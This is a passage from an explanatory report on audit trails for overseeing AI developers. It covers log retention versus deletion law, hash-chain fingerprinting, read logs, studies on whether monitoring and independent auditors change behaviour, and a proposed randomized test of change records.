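Laws can conflict on how long to keep the logs. The EU's data protection regulation requires AI developers that handle the personal data of people in the EU to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets people request deletion, with exceptions that include legal claims. But a court can order a company to preserve evidence. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chat outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep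 new outputs ended that September.

A company can reduce the conflict by planning for deletion. If the hash chain contains only a fingerprint of each transcript, made with a random number stored beside the transcript, the company can delete the transcript and the number and still verify the chain. It should add an entry stating what it deleted, when, and under which rule. A later reviewer would then know that the transcript had existed and the stated reason for deleting it, but not what it contained. The company should finish reviewing transcripts from a coverage gap before deleting any that it may lawfully keep.

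The company also needs to record who reads the audit trail. This reading log can reveal that someone was snooping on a colleague or copying customers' data, and it helps reviewers weigh testimony. If B opened the change record the evening before J interviewed B, B's answers may reflect the record more than B's memory. B did nothing wrong by reading it, but J should know. The reading log needs the same outside witness as the trail.

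### Whether audit trails change behaviour

The best evidence that access logs affect behaviour comes from a hospital. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information*, studied 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught looking at patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them, and four did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no warning. The researchers did not assign people at random, but the difference is very large. All 444 had left entries in the log, so the difference came from somebody responding to those entries.

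Experiments with audits support the same conclusion. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that couldn't be accounted for fell by about eight percentage points. The reduction was useful, but much of the loss continued even though the villages knew auditors would come.

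The auditor's independence matters as well. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. This is relevant to AI because, as the Reuters story notes, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

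Recording alone may have no detectable effect. In Washington, D.C., Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 police officers and found no significant difference in the use of force or in complaints. Perhaps the officers were already behaving as they would on camera, or perhaps they didn't expect anyone to watch the footage. Uber's recordings of its operators, which no one watched, are a similar case.

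Nobody appears to have measured whether audit trails of oversight changes reduce coverage gaps or incidents at an AI developer. A company could test this by introducing change records to its teams in a random order over several months. It should compare the total length of the gaps that heartbeats and planted violations reveal in each team, including gaps that nobody recorded. The number of recorded pauses would be a poor measure because it would rise simply because people had started recording them. A company with only a few major pauses a year might need years to get a clear result, so several developers would have to pool their data. The experiment would also provide little evidence about AI agents, which may not respond to the prospect of a review as people do.
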